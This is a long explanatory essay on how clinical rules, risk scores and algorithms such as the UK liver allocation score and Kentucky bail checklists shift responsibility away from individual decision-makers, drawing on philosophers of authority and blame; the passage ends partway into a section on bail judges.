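# How rules and decision-support tools shift responsibility for decisions away from individuals

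## How does a decision move from a person into a rule?

Doctors, judges, welfare officials and others who make decisions about individual people usually work with instructions and calculations that someone else prepared. A *rule* here is an instruction, fixed in advance, about what to do in a class of cases. In medicine, most rules are *clinical guidelines* or *protocols*. Clinical guidelines are published recommendations for treating a condition, usually written by an expert committee and formally advisory. Protocols are local step-by-step instructions that a hospital or clinic expects its staff to follow. A *decision-support tool* is a score, formula or computer program that gives the decision-maker a prediction or recommendation. Rules and tools each take over part of a decision, but people disagree about whether responsibility for that part also moves, and to whom.

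### One patient, five ways of deciding

In a hypothetical case, a family doctor sees a woman of 72 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart and so raises the risk of a stroke. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower that risk but raise the risk of serious bleeding. She fell twice last winter and does not much like taking tablets.

Suppose first that the doctor has only his training and experience. He must judge for himself which facts matter, how likely a stroke and a bleed are, and how bad a bleed would be compared with a stroke. He talks it over with the patient and decides what to do. If she asks why, he has to give his own reasons.

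Now suppose a committee has written a guideline recommending an anticoagulant for most people over 65 with this condition. The committee has read the trials and weighed the benefits and risks for patients in general, so he no longer has to. He still decides whether this patient is the sort the committee had in mind, whether the falls change anything, and whether to follow the advice at all. But instead of asking what he should do, he now asks whether he has a reason not to do the usual thing.

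The clinic then turns the guideline into a protocol. Every patient over 65 with atrial fibrillation gets a specified drug at a specified dose within a week, unless one of four listed exclusions applies, and falls are not on the list. The doctor now mostly checks whether the diagnosis is right and whether an exclusion applies. He can still refuse to follow the protocol, which counts as a *departure* (or override), but he will have to explain it to someone.

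With a point score, by contrast, the doctor adds up points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and an earlier stroke, and reads off a yearly risk from the total. That figure is a *prediction* of how likely an outcome is, whereas a *recommendation* is about what to do given that likelihood. A doctor who receives only "four per cent a year" no longer estimates the risk but still decides whether it justifies treatment. Once somebody prints "treat at two points or more" under the table, the doctor has handed over that decision too. Kentucky's legislators did the same thing to judges when they attached a presumption about bail to a risk score. The doctor can still do the sum by hand, see which items produced the total, and notice that the score doesn't include falls.

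Finally, the clinic buys a computer model trained on the records of many thousands of patients. It flags the woman as high risk and recommends the drug. This is an *opaque AI output*, a result whose user cannot inspect or follow how it was produced. The doctor can accept or refuse the recommendation, and his *sign-off*, or formal approval, puts it into effect. Formally, he is as free to decide as he was at the start, but he lacks the information he needs to use that freedom. He hesitates because of her falls, but he cannot tell whether the model already took them into account, so he does not know whether his doubt adds new information or counts the falls twice.

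These five arrangements differ in how much of the decision other people have already made and in how well the person facing the patient can see how they made it. The two vary separately, and a bare prediction from an opaque model can leave a doctor more to decide than a strict paper protocol does. The five arrangements therefore do not form a steady progression from freedom to none.

### Who is responsible, and in what sense

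The patient will never meet the people behind the guideline, the protocol and the model. The *rule author* writes the rule or builds the tool. In the example, the rule authors are the guideline committee, the statisticians who worked out the points, and the company that trained the model. The *adopter*, here the clinic, puts the rule or tool into force. The *applier*, here the doctor, uses it on a case. One body can hold two of these roles, for instance when a hospital writes its own protocol.

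The word "responsible" also has several meanings, and people arguing about rules often shift from one to another. A person has *causal responsibility* for an outcome if their act helped cause it. The *duties of a role* are what a person's post obliges them to do. *Answerability* means being the person who can properly be asked to explain and justify a decision, *blameworthiness* means deserving moral criticism for it, and *liability* means being legally bound to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

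Different kinds of responsibility for the same decision can fall on different parties. Suppose a hospital protocol contains the wrong antibiotic dose for patients with poor kidney function. The pharmacist who drafted it copied the figure from an outdated table without bothering to check it. The medical director put the protocol into force. A second pharmacist was supposed to recheck all protocols each year but fell ill, so this one went unchecked. One night a nurse with no reason to doubt the figure gave the dose, and the patient lost her hearing.

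The nurse's act caused the injury most directly. Rechecking was part of the second pharmacist's job, although hardly anyone would blame a sick man for missing it. If anyone is to blame, it is the drafter. The family can properly ask the medical director why the hospital was working with that figure. Where the law makes employers pay for the negligence of their staff, the hospital pays. We therefore learn little from hearing that a rule "took responsibility away" from the nurse unless we know which kind of responsibility is meant, because she is not to blame even though she gave the dose.

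### From advice to binding practice

Different people turn advice into something a clinician cannot in practice refuse. They do it in small steps, most of which look technical.

The first step is the evidence review, in which reviewers choose the question, the studies that count and the outcomes to tabulate. If they tabulate strokes and major bleeds but leave out bruising, worry and the nuisance of a daily tablet, people who later rely on the table won't see those outcomes. A committee then turns the table into a recommendation that begins with "Offer" or "Consider". Trials seldom include many people who are very old or have several illnesses, so committee members use their judgement where evidence is missing, and they may vote when they disagree. Readers of the recommendation may not know whether the vote was unanimous or nine to six.

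Next the committee grades its recommendation. Under GRADE, a scheme that many guideline bodies use, a weak recommendation means that many well-informed patients would reasonably choose otherwise. This qualification tends to be lost when the recommendation becomes a protocol, because a protocol needs instructions definite enough for a tired person to carry out.

The protocol also needs a number, and here a value choice enters that is easy to miss, because the result looks like a finding. Let *p* be a patient's yearly risk of stroke without the drug, *r* the share of strokes that the drug prevents, *b* the yearly risk of a serious bleed that the drug adds, and *w* the number of bleeds that one counts as equal in badness to one stroke. The drug does more good than harm when

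*p* × *r* × *w* > *b*,

which puts the threshold for treatment at *p* = *b* / (*r* × *w*).

Suppose the drug prevents two thirds of strokes and adds a one per cent yearly risk of bleeding. If a stroke is as bad as a bleed, the threshold for treatment is a yearly stroke risk of 1.5 per cent. If a stroke is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.5 per cent. A patient with a yearly stroke risk of one per cent therefore gets the drug only under the second weighting, even though the evidence is the same. Trials can measure the drug's effects, *r* and *b*, but not the weighting, *w*. Researchers can ask patients how they weigh the two harms, but patients differ, and somebody still has to decide whose weighting goes into the rule.

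The clinic's managers now adopt the threshold as local protocol, and their software staff build it into the computer system. It can take the form of an order set, which is a ready-made bundle of prescriptions and tests that a doctor confirms with a click, or an alert that appears when a patient above the threshold has no prescription. An alert also has its own threshold. Lowering it catches more missed patients but interrupts more doctors unnecessarily, so whoever sets it decides how many unnecessary interruptions to accept for each missed patient caught.

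The clinic then reports, for audit, what share of its eligible patients take the drug, and a funder pays a bonus if that share is above, say, 90 per cent. Setting that threshold is also a judgement, because it assumes that doctors will have good reason to depart from the rule for no more than one patient in ten. A doctor whose patients are frailer than average will either look careless or prescribe the drug to some of them against his own view.

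In the last step, doctors must justify any departure from the protocol in writing. Following the protocol now takes one click and no explanation, while departing from it takes a signed paragraph. The guideline that started this process is still formally advisory (its force in court is a separate matter), and nobody at any step decided to make it compulsory.

### Why institutions do it

Consistency and speed are both good reasons to turn a decision into a rule. Two patients with the same condition should not get different treatment because different doctors were on duty. Protocols for cardiac arrest exist because nobody has time to reason from first principles during one.

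Of the reasons for moving a decision into a rule, accuracy has been studied the longest. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions of human behaviour made by expert judgement with those made by a formula or table. He reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He also said that an expert should sometimes overrule the formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg. Experts, however, make such exceptions too often. Meehl's comparison covers only predictions, so it supports using a formula to estimate a patient's risk of stroke, but it doesn't help decide whether treatment should start at a risk of 0.5 or 1.5 per cent.

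The remaining reason is the burden of deciding itself. In *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit define a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for avoiding or simplifying a series of ordinary decisions. They sort these strategies by who does the work and when. Making a rule takes much effort beforehand and little at the moment of decision. Delegating takes little effort from the delegator at either time, because someone else does the work. On this scheme, a committee that writes a guideline is making a rule, while a doctor who habitually follows it is doing something much closer to delegating. The doctor avoids the work but also gives up some of the knowledge needed to explain the result.

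### Who gets the liver

In the allocation of donated livers in the United Kingdom, we can date when the decision moved from people into a rule and name those who moved it. Donated livers are scarce. When BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* appeared, about 700 people were waiting for one, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year.

Until March 2018, each UK transplant centre had its own zone of donor hospitals. A liver from a donor who had died by brain-stem criteria went first to the most urgent patients nationally. If none of them needed it, the centre for that zone received the offer for its ordinary waiting list, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The centre's clinicians then chose the recipient by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor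 livers in the United Kingdom*. They already had a formula to guide their judgement, UKELD, which calculates the severity of liver disease from a few blood measurements, but they could still look at their own list and put a patient they knew first.

The change began with a brief to a working group formed in November 2013. The group was to find the scheme with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival counted from registration, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy document from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system. Much of the later dispute stems from this brief, which left out how well people live while they wait. As *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes, the developers simulated three principles: need, utility (how well a patient would do with the organ) and benefit (the net gain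 in years of life). Benefit best met the brief's criteria, and the group recommended it in November 2014.

The result was the National Liver Offering Scheme, in force since 20 March 2018, and its Transplant Benefit Score. For each eligible patient, the computer predicts survival with the liver on offer and survival without a transplant, and the score is the difference between the two. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, several blood values and the size of any tumour, and 6 about the donor and the match. Only patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight are ranked, and the computer calculates scores to five decimal places. A smaller group of patients, those with "variant syndromes" such as intractable itch, are not scored. The computer sends one in ten of these livers, chosen at random, to their list, which is ordered by waiting time.

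Staff at a national office, Hub Operations, generate the ranking and offer the liver for the named patient at the top. The centre has 45 minutes to answer. Under the policy, the surgeon remains responsible for deciding whether to accept, but may accept only for the named patient, and so can refuse a liver but no longer chooses who receives it. The working group, its statisticians and the Liver Advisory Group, a standing committee of NHS Blood and Transplant, wrote the rule, and NHS Blood and Transplant adopted it. Applying it is split between Hub Operations, which runs the ranking, and the surgeon, who accepts or declines the offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* adds that specialist nurses, who used to make the offers, now have hours more for donor families and clinical work.

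The rule covers only some livers. Centres still choose the recipient for livers from donors who died after their heart stopped, and for "fast-track" livers that others have declined. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 liver transplants of every kind between March 2018 and September 2025, of which 2,598, or roughly two in five, went to patients on the two named lists. The body that adopted the rule can also return the decision to centres. During the first wave of COVID-19, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, centres could use a liver offered to a named patient for any clinically urgent patient of their own.

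#### The dispute over age

The liver transplant score favours older patients, although a score based on years of life gained would be expected to favour the young. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace this to a single technical decision. The model counts survival only up to five years because, in the developers' words, the data for that period "were readily available". Nearly every group of patients can expect to live for about four and a half of those years after a transplant, so the differences in score come almost entirely from expected survival without one. Younger people tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores.

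In an invented example, an older patient who would live one year without the liver and four and a half of the next five with it scores 3.5. A younger patient who would live three of those years without it and four and a half with it scores 1.5. Over their whole lifetimes, though, the transplant might give the older patient eleven more years and the younger one thirty. A patient group pointed out this effect through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

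Narayanan and colleagues also describe a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. She discovered the score by accident, found that her liver doctors knew little about it, and learned that no physician could override it and that she could not appeal. A consultant in Birmingham told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. BBC News reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* cites BBC figures that put the gap before 2018 at about 40 days for people aged 26 to 39.

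Waiting times alone are weak evidence, because less sick patients should wait longer. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient organisations, quotes stronger evidence from a modelling study. The study found that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the UK list would have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with the most urgent disease.

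Besides the problem with age, the model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, and for the first three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* for algorithms that patients and clinicians can understand. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the fault stayed hidden because the developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so nothing looked odd until someone ran simulated patients through both. Those responsible for the rule revised its estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 they set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, although it had been statistically significant. The Liver Advisory Group had earlier chosen which registration years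 the model should use as its baseline, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). Surgeons at the bedside don't make these decisions, any of which can change the order of the national waiting list.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied to the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. The evidence partly supports this. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found fewer deaths than under the old system, but they suspect the cause may be better estimates of need or the simultaneous move from regional to national lists. NHS Blood and Transplant's own later figures are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list; since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival one year after transplant has not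 changed significantly. A reader who replied to the essay also fairly pointed out that the old system used a statistical rule too, with fewer variables.

A formal review followed. In *NLOS* (29 September 2025), PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often strikes in early adulthood, welcomes the draft report's main recommendations: a score based on need that also covers quality of life, no use of age as an unadjusted variable, a tool that lets people calculate a score themselves, and an immediate appeals process. The charity also complains that changes that advisory bodies had already agreed were still not in place after more than five years. In November, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still working out the effects of the recommendations. In December, the organisation's medical director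 for transplantation, Manas (2025), announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe's name is also on the 2023 letter about implausible output. The version of the allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still uses the patient's age to calculate the score.

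## Does following a rule relieve the person who follows it?

Other people decide which patient is at the top of the national liver list, so few would blame a surgeon who accepts a liver for that patient if the ranking is wrong. A nurse who gives a patient ten times the usual dose of a drug because somebody misplaced a decimal point in the protocol has also followed a faulty rule, but the protocol would be a weak excuse because nurses know roughly what a normal dose is. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about when following a faulty rule counts as a defence. They have mostly considered citizens and statutes, but their arguments apply fairly well to clinics. The arguments concern blameworthiness, and courts decide liability on other grounds.

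### Letting someone else weigh the reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, the most influential modern one, gives the person who follows a rule a strong defence. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting their will to someone else's. Ordinary advice gives a person one more reason to weigh, but on his account an authoritative directive gives them both a reason to act and a reason not to act on certain opposing considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that these together make up a *pre-emptive reason*.

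Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to check every patient's identity before a blood transfusion. At four in the morning, a nurse who has looked after the same man all week has reasons to skip the check, because it will wake him and she knows who he is. If the rule has authority over her, she should not weigh these reasons against the benefit of checking. The hospital already considered lost sleep and familiar patients when it made the rule, so she would be counting them twice.

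Raz's test for whether a directive has this authority is called the *normal justification thesis*. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) explains that one person normally has authority over another if the other is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the person's directives and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For a nurse, those reasons are mostly her patients' interests, so the dosing protocol has authority over her if her patients fare better when she follows it than when she works out each dose herself. That may be because the protocol's authors know more than she does, or because people need to coordinate, as a team does when restarting a heart.

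The test can give different results for different people. Raz's example is a pharmacologist, who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on subjects she knows less about. Similarly, a guideline on anticoagulants could have authority over a family doctor but not over the blood specialist who helped run the trials.

If Raz is right, following a rule does relieve the person who follows it. He holds that people should follow a legitimate authority's directive even when it is mistaken. He was writing about what people ought to do, and blame is a separate question, but it is hard to see how someone could deserve blame for doing what they ought to have done.

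A clinical guideline fits this picture less well than a protocol because it is formally advisory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *theoretical* authority, whose judgement is a reason to believe something, from a *practical* authority, whose directive is a reason to do something. A guideline committee looks more like a theoretical authority. For Raz, the two work in much the same way, since a person who trusts an expert does not average the expert's opinion with their own guess. A doctor who follows a guideline can therefore use the same defence, but cannot claim that following it was compulsory.

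In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2011) objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A doctor might treat her patients better if she did whatever the retired professor next door told her, but that would not give the professor a right to her obedience. Darwall instead links authority to holding people accountable, which a hospital can do to its nurses but the professor cannot do to the doctor. This objection weakens Raz's theory of authority more than it weakens the follower's excuse. If the professor's advice is excellent but one day turns out wrong, the doctor who followed it still has a good defence, even if she had no duty to follow it.

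### Who may make an exception

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, was more interested in cases where a rule fails to serve its purpose. His *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) begins with ordinary generalisations. Legislators set the minimum driving age at sixteen because they want responsible drivers, knowing that some younger teenagers would drive safely and some older ones will not. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not exclude bears. People who treat such a generalisation as a rule of thumb set it aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose. For Schauer, it becomes a real rule only when people treat it as a reason for acting even in those cases. The same instructions can therefore be a rule of thumb in one clinic and a rule in the next, depending on how the staff treat them.

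He defends these stricter rules partly because they can reduce error. Officials who may make an exception whenever a rule looks silly will sometimes misjudge when it is. A procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that makes ten, even if each of the six looks plainly unjust on its own.

The other part is about who has the power to make exceptions. Schauer imagines a police officer who is convinced that bugging a suspect without a court order would prevent serious crimes. Even if the officer is right, Schauer would be reluctant to let him do it, because the exception is not on the legal list and adding to the list is someone else's job. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. On this view, a protocol on anticoagulants that lists four exclusions also reserves for the managers the power to decide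 whether to add a fifth.

That seems to relieve the doctor, who can hardly be blamed for not using a power he did not have. Schauer does not go that far. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that people always ought to do what they think best after considering everything, including the value of having rules. On that assumption, a person who obeys a rule against her own judgement acts irrationally, and perhaps immorally. Schauer argues that the people who design the system are still right to stop her from acting on her judgement if they expect people like her to make more mistakes when free to use their own. He calls this the *asymmetry of authority*. The designers' good reason to demand obedience need not be a good reason for her to obey, so the power to make exceptions can pass to the rule's author while the person who obeys still has to justify obeying.

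### Obeying is also a choice

A doctor who follows a guideline has chosen to follow it, and chooses again with each patient. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, in *Second-Order Decisions*, describe delegation as exporting a decision to someone else. The person who delegates is still responsible for choosing someone sensible. Someone who leaves a baby with a careless friend, for example, is responsible for choosing that friend, even if the friend makes every decision after that.

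Having agreed to obey a rule also does little to relieve a person of responsibility when the wrong is evident. In *The Gap*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1991) points out that promising to commit a murder does nothing to weaken the moral case against it. If it did, a person could become obliged to kill by making the same promise to enough people. He thinks the same is true of promising to steal a dime. Alexander is arguing against the idea that consent gives law its moral force, but his argument applies equally to employment contracts. A nurse's promise to follow hospital protocols gives her no reason to administer a dose she can see is lethal.

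Raz's defenders can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the limits of a directive with the example of a workplace manager. Her instruction may displace an employee's view that another method would be more efficient, but she may have no authority over the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. However, most faulty rules in medicine do not look dangerous or immoral to the people using them, and those people plead ignorance.

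*When Ignorance is No Excuse*, by Alvarez and Littlejohn, reports little disagreement that ignorance of the facts excuses people when the ignorance is not itself culpable. In their example, if you did not know that someone had put arsenic in the sugar, you are not to blame for putting it in the tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* adds that, on a common view, people must know what they are doing under the right description to be morally responsible for it. A nurse may know that she is giving "the protocol dose" without knowing that the dose is toxic.

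Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when ignorance is culpable. *Volitionists* hold that people are to blame for not knowing something only if they knew they should find out more. *Attributionists* hold that people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

Suppose a doctor prescribes from a guideline withdrawn six months ago because he deleted the email announcing the withdrawal without reading it. Volitionists will blame him if he thought he should read the email and deleted it anyway. If the thought never crossed his mind, they will not blame him, at least not for the deletion. Attributionists will want to know why it never crossed his mind. If he opens every email about parking and none about drugs, he has shown what he cares about, but if he has been covering for two absent colleagues all month, he probably has not.

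Philosophers have not settled whether blame requires awareness of wrongdoing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists this question as one of the two main debates in the field. For people who follow rules, the attributionist answer, that awareness is not required, seems better. Following a rule out of habit stops the thought "I ought to check" from arising, so on the volitionist view, which requires awareness, a doctor would become less open to blame the less he thought. A volitionist can reply that the blame belongs to an earlier moment, when the doctor noticed that he was falling behind with his reading and did nothing about it, but this reply works only if there was such a moment.

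### The gap

The arguments for and against relief from responsibility can both be right, because they concern different people's decisions. Alexander's "gap" is the difference between what we have reason to do and what we have reason to require in our rules. An authority can be right to issue a rule without exceptions and punish everyone who breaks it, even when a person subject to the rule is right to break it in a particular case.

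Alexander gives two causes for the gap. People who write rules make mistakes, but their rules still need some finality, since endlessly reopening them would do more harm than leaving them imperfect. People who apply rules also make mistakes, and do better with blunt instructions that are easy to follow and monitor. In *The Rule of Rules*, Alexander and Emily Sherwin later trace the gap to the use of rules to settle questions with authority, since a settlement is of little use if everyone who disagrees with it may ignore it.

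The obvious remedy is for the rule to tell people to follow the protocol unless, all things considered, they have better reason not to. Alexander replies that such a rule is worth almost nothing as a rule, because people must again use the judgement it was meant to replace. Schauer suggested a presumption instead, under which people may depart from the rule only for especially weighty reasons. This narrows the gap but does not close it, because in some cases the reasons for departing will be better than the reasons for following, but not by the margin the presumption requires.

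Schauer also considered punishing mistaken departures from a rule very severely and leaving justified ones unpunished, so that people would depart only when they were nearly certain they were right. Alexander thinks this might still permit too many bad departures. It would also punish people who tried to do the right thing but misjudged it. Punishing everyone who departs from the rule would deter more, but both men doubt that people could bring themselves to punish someone who had turned out to be right.

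Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, calls the problem real but manageable, and Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, give reasons to think the gap might be closed. But Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, his memoir of the late Schauer, describes the issues in their joint articles as still unresolved. If he is right, a hospital's disciplinary record is poor evidence of blameworthiness, because the hospital may be right to punish a nurse who deserves no blame for breaking a rule, or to praise one who deserves some blame for following it.

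### A thousand cases

Suppose a clinic decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether to admit a patient. The rule gives the wrong answer in 40 of them, while a doctor using only her own judgement would be wrong in 70. She follows the rule in all but 20 cases.

Let *k* be the number of departures that correct an error in the rule. Because there are only two possible answers, each of the other 20 − *k* departures turns a right answer into a wrong one. The rule's remaining errors number 40 − *k*, so the total is

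(40 − *k*) + (20 − *k*) = 60 − 2*k*.

Departing therefore beats strict obedience only if *k* is more than 10, that is, if more than half of her departures are right.

| Correct departures (*k*) | Errors left where she followed the rule | Errors she made by departing | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departures at all | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 15 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

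This standard is demanding because the rule is wrong in only 4 per cent of cases. A doctor who departed from it at random would be right about once in 25 times. To meet the standard, she needs evidence strong enough to raise the chance that the rule is wrong in the case before her from 4 per cent to over 50 per cent.

When *k* is 15, she is good at spotting exceptions, which makes her harder to excuse for the 25 cases in which she followed the rule and it was wrong. She is blameless if those cases looked just like the 955 in which she followed it and it was right. But if some of them showed the same signs as the 15 errors she caught, and she let them through because it was late on a Friday, following the rule does not excuse her for those.

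When *k* is 5, three out of four of her departures make things worse. If she cannot tell her good doubts from her bad ones, she would do better to follow the rule in all 20 cases. She would then be blameless for following it in the five where it was wrong, even though she had doubted it each time. But a doubt that is right one time in four is still much better than chance, so it easily justifies calling a colleague, even though it doesn't justify departing from the rule.

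The doctor may also be able to tell her strong doubts from her weak ones. Suppose that in the five cases where she was right to depart from the rule, the blood result plainly belonged to another patient, while in the other 15 she only had a bad feeling. If she departed only in those five, total errors would fall to 35. This is a small example of Alexander's gap. A manager who expects staff to depart 20 times and be correct in five is right to forbid departures, because that cuts errors from 50 to 40, but a doctor who has the wrong patient's blood result is still right to depart.

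The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true of admissions. Suppose that wrongly sending a patient home does nine times as much harm as wrongly admitting one, and that the rule is to send the patient home in all 20 doubtful cases. Following the rule causes five serious errors, or 45 units of harm, while admitting all 20 patients causes 15 minor errors, or 15 units. The doctor with the poor record is now right to depart from the rule every time, although she makes more errors by doing so. At these weights, following the rule and departing from it do equal expected harm when the rule has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

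In practice, the doctor does not know her *k*, because she seldom learns what would have happened if a patient she admitted had stayed home. Only careful measurement can show whether real departures from the rule are more like the 15 or the five.

### Three conditions for relief

These arguments suggest that a rule relieves the person who follows it of responsibility when she has good reason to trust it, can see no sign that the case is an exception, and is really free to depart from it or object to it.

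The need for good grounds comes from Raz's own theory. Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that the theory requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. A nurse who would have followed any instructions she was given is not excused because the protocol happens to be excellent. She does not need to have read the trials, though, as long as she knows that pharmacists draft the protocols, that someone rechecks them every year and that the hospital has corrected mistakes before. If she hears that nobody rechecked them this year, her grounds are weaker.

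The condition about visible exceptions answers a problem that Quigley finds in Raz. In Quigley's example, a government reasonably restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman living beside a boundary has a sick relative a few streets across it who is not getting proper care. She is no expert on epidemics, but she knows something about this case that the lawmakers could not have known, which Quigley calls *accidental expertise*. To find out whether the rule should bind her here, she has to weigh the same reasons that the rule was supposed to spare her from weighing.

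Quigley's solution is to treat obedience as a habit that certain warning signs interrupt, which describes good clinical practice rather well. A nurse cannot rethink every dose, but she stops when a figure looks ten times too high. What counts as a visible sign depends on her training and the harm at stake, as the admissions example shows, and also on what she could easily look up. The doctor whose patient keeps falling finds no mention of falls among the exclusions in his protocol. Whoever wrote it may have considered falls and decided that they did not matter, or may have forgotten them. If the guideline behind the protocol discusses the point, he can find out which in ten minutes, and he can hardly plead ignorance if he does not look.

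A rule can excuse the person who follows it only if she was free to refuse. Someone who could not refuse also has an excuse, but it comes from the pressure on her and would be just as good if the rule were worthless. A person who says "I followed the rule because I had good reason to trust it" implies that she would have done something else if she had seen a good reason not to follow it. Someone who would have complied whatever she saw cannot honestly say that. How much pressure excuses a person also depends on how strong it is. A doctor who sees a clear warning and complies to avoid writing a paragraph of justification is to blame. A junior nurse who complies because her manager has threatened to dismiss her is much less to blame, although she can usually still tell someone about the problem.

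The nurse who gave the wrong antibiotic dose at night meets all three conditions, provided that she could have questioned the figure. If the patient had reported ringing in the ears after the previous dose, she would not need to know pharmacology to see that this might matter. If she then gave the next dose without calling anyone, she would share the blame, but the pharmacist who carelessly copied the figure would be no less to blame.

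The rule for using the liver score left doctors almost no freedom. Nobody could override Sarah Meredith's place in the ranking, so her doctors are not to blame for failing to do so. But this does not explain why they knew so little about the score, since the allocation policy did not prevent them from finding out how it worked and telling her.

### What the follower still owes

A person relieved of blame for an outcome still has several duties, including a duty to keep noticing signs that the rule may be wrong. Raz's theory allows for this because, as Quigley points out, a pre-emptive reason bars people only from acting on the considerations it excludes, not from thinking about them. A nurse can follow a protocol while suspecting that it is wrong.

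A doctor who follows a rule despite doubting it should report her doubts. Suppose a clinic's rule makes 40 errors in a thousand cases, and she doubts it in 20 of those cases but is right in only five. She follows the rule in all 20 and reports each one. The rule's author finds that the five errors involved mislabelled blood results and adds a check for that. If the next thousand cases are similar, the amended rule will make 35 errors. There would be 40 if she followed the original rule without reporting her doubts, and 50 if she acted on all of them. However, the five patients in the first thousand still got the wrong decision, and the reports help only if someone reads them.

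She also owes the family a limited explanation. She can truthfully say that she gave that dose because she followed the protocol, but she should direct them to someone who can say whether the dose was right and how the figure came to be in the protocol. If everyone else involved was also not at fault, the family faces what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

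Finally, the nurse who gave the antibiotic should help put things right as far as her job allows. She can call a doctor as soon as the patient complains about her hearing, accurately record what she gave, and make sure the pharmacy knows. She also has to stop using the figure, because if another patient with poor kidney function is due the same dose the following night, she can no longer say she had no reason to doubt it.

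## Do people act and blame differently when a recommendation was followed?

Philosophers ask whether following a rule should excuse someone, but a judge or a doctor may care more about whether it will excuse them when a newspaper, a manager or a family asks who made the decision. People who expect less blame for a mistake if they followed advice have a reason to follow it, even when it tells them nothing new. To test whether they do this, a researcher needs people who already have the information and then start to receive the advice. Bail judges in Kentucky were in that position in June 2011.

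### Bail by telephone

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may wait for trial at home. The judge can require a payment first, called money bail, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Release also carries risks, because some defendants fail to appear in court or commit new offences, both of which researchers call pretrial misconduct.

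*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges made bail decisions. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned the judge and described the case. The judge decided within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. Before the call, the officer had filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added seven points, while a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address each added two. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers could tell the judge the risk level but did not pass on the points.

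House Bill 463, a state law that took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist and its weights stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" over the telephone was enough.

Nine in ten cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent of cases. To match what judges were already doing, legislators would have had to set the cutoff below 4 points instead of below 14. They chose the higher cutoff because they wanted fewer people in jail. The same evidence could have supported either cutoff, as with the threshold for giving an anticoagulant.

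### How far the judges moved

Albright used court records of about 131,000 cases from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, a period in which the scoring did not change (her main table lists 142,466). She counted only the first bail decision in each case. She left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed along with the recommendation.

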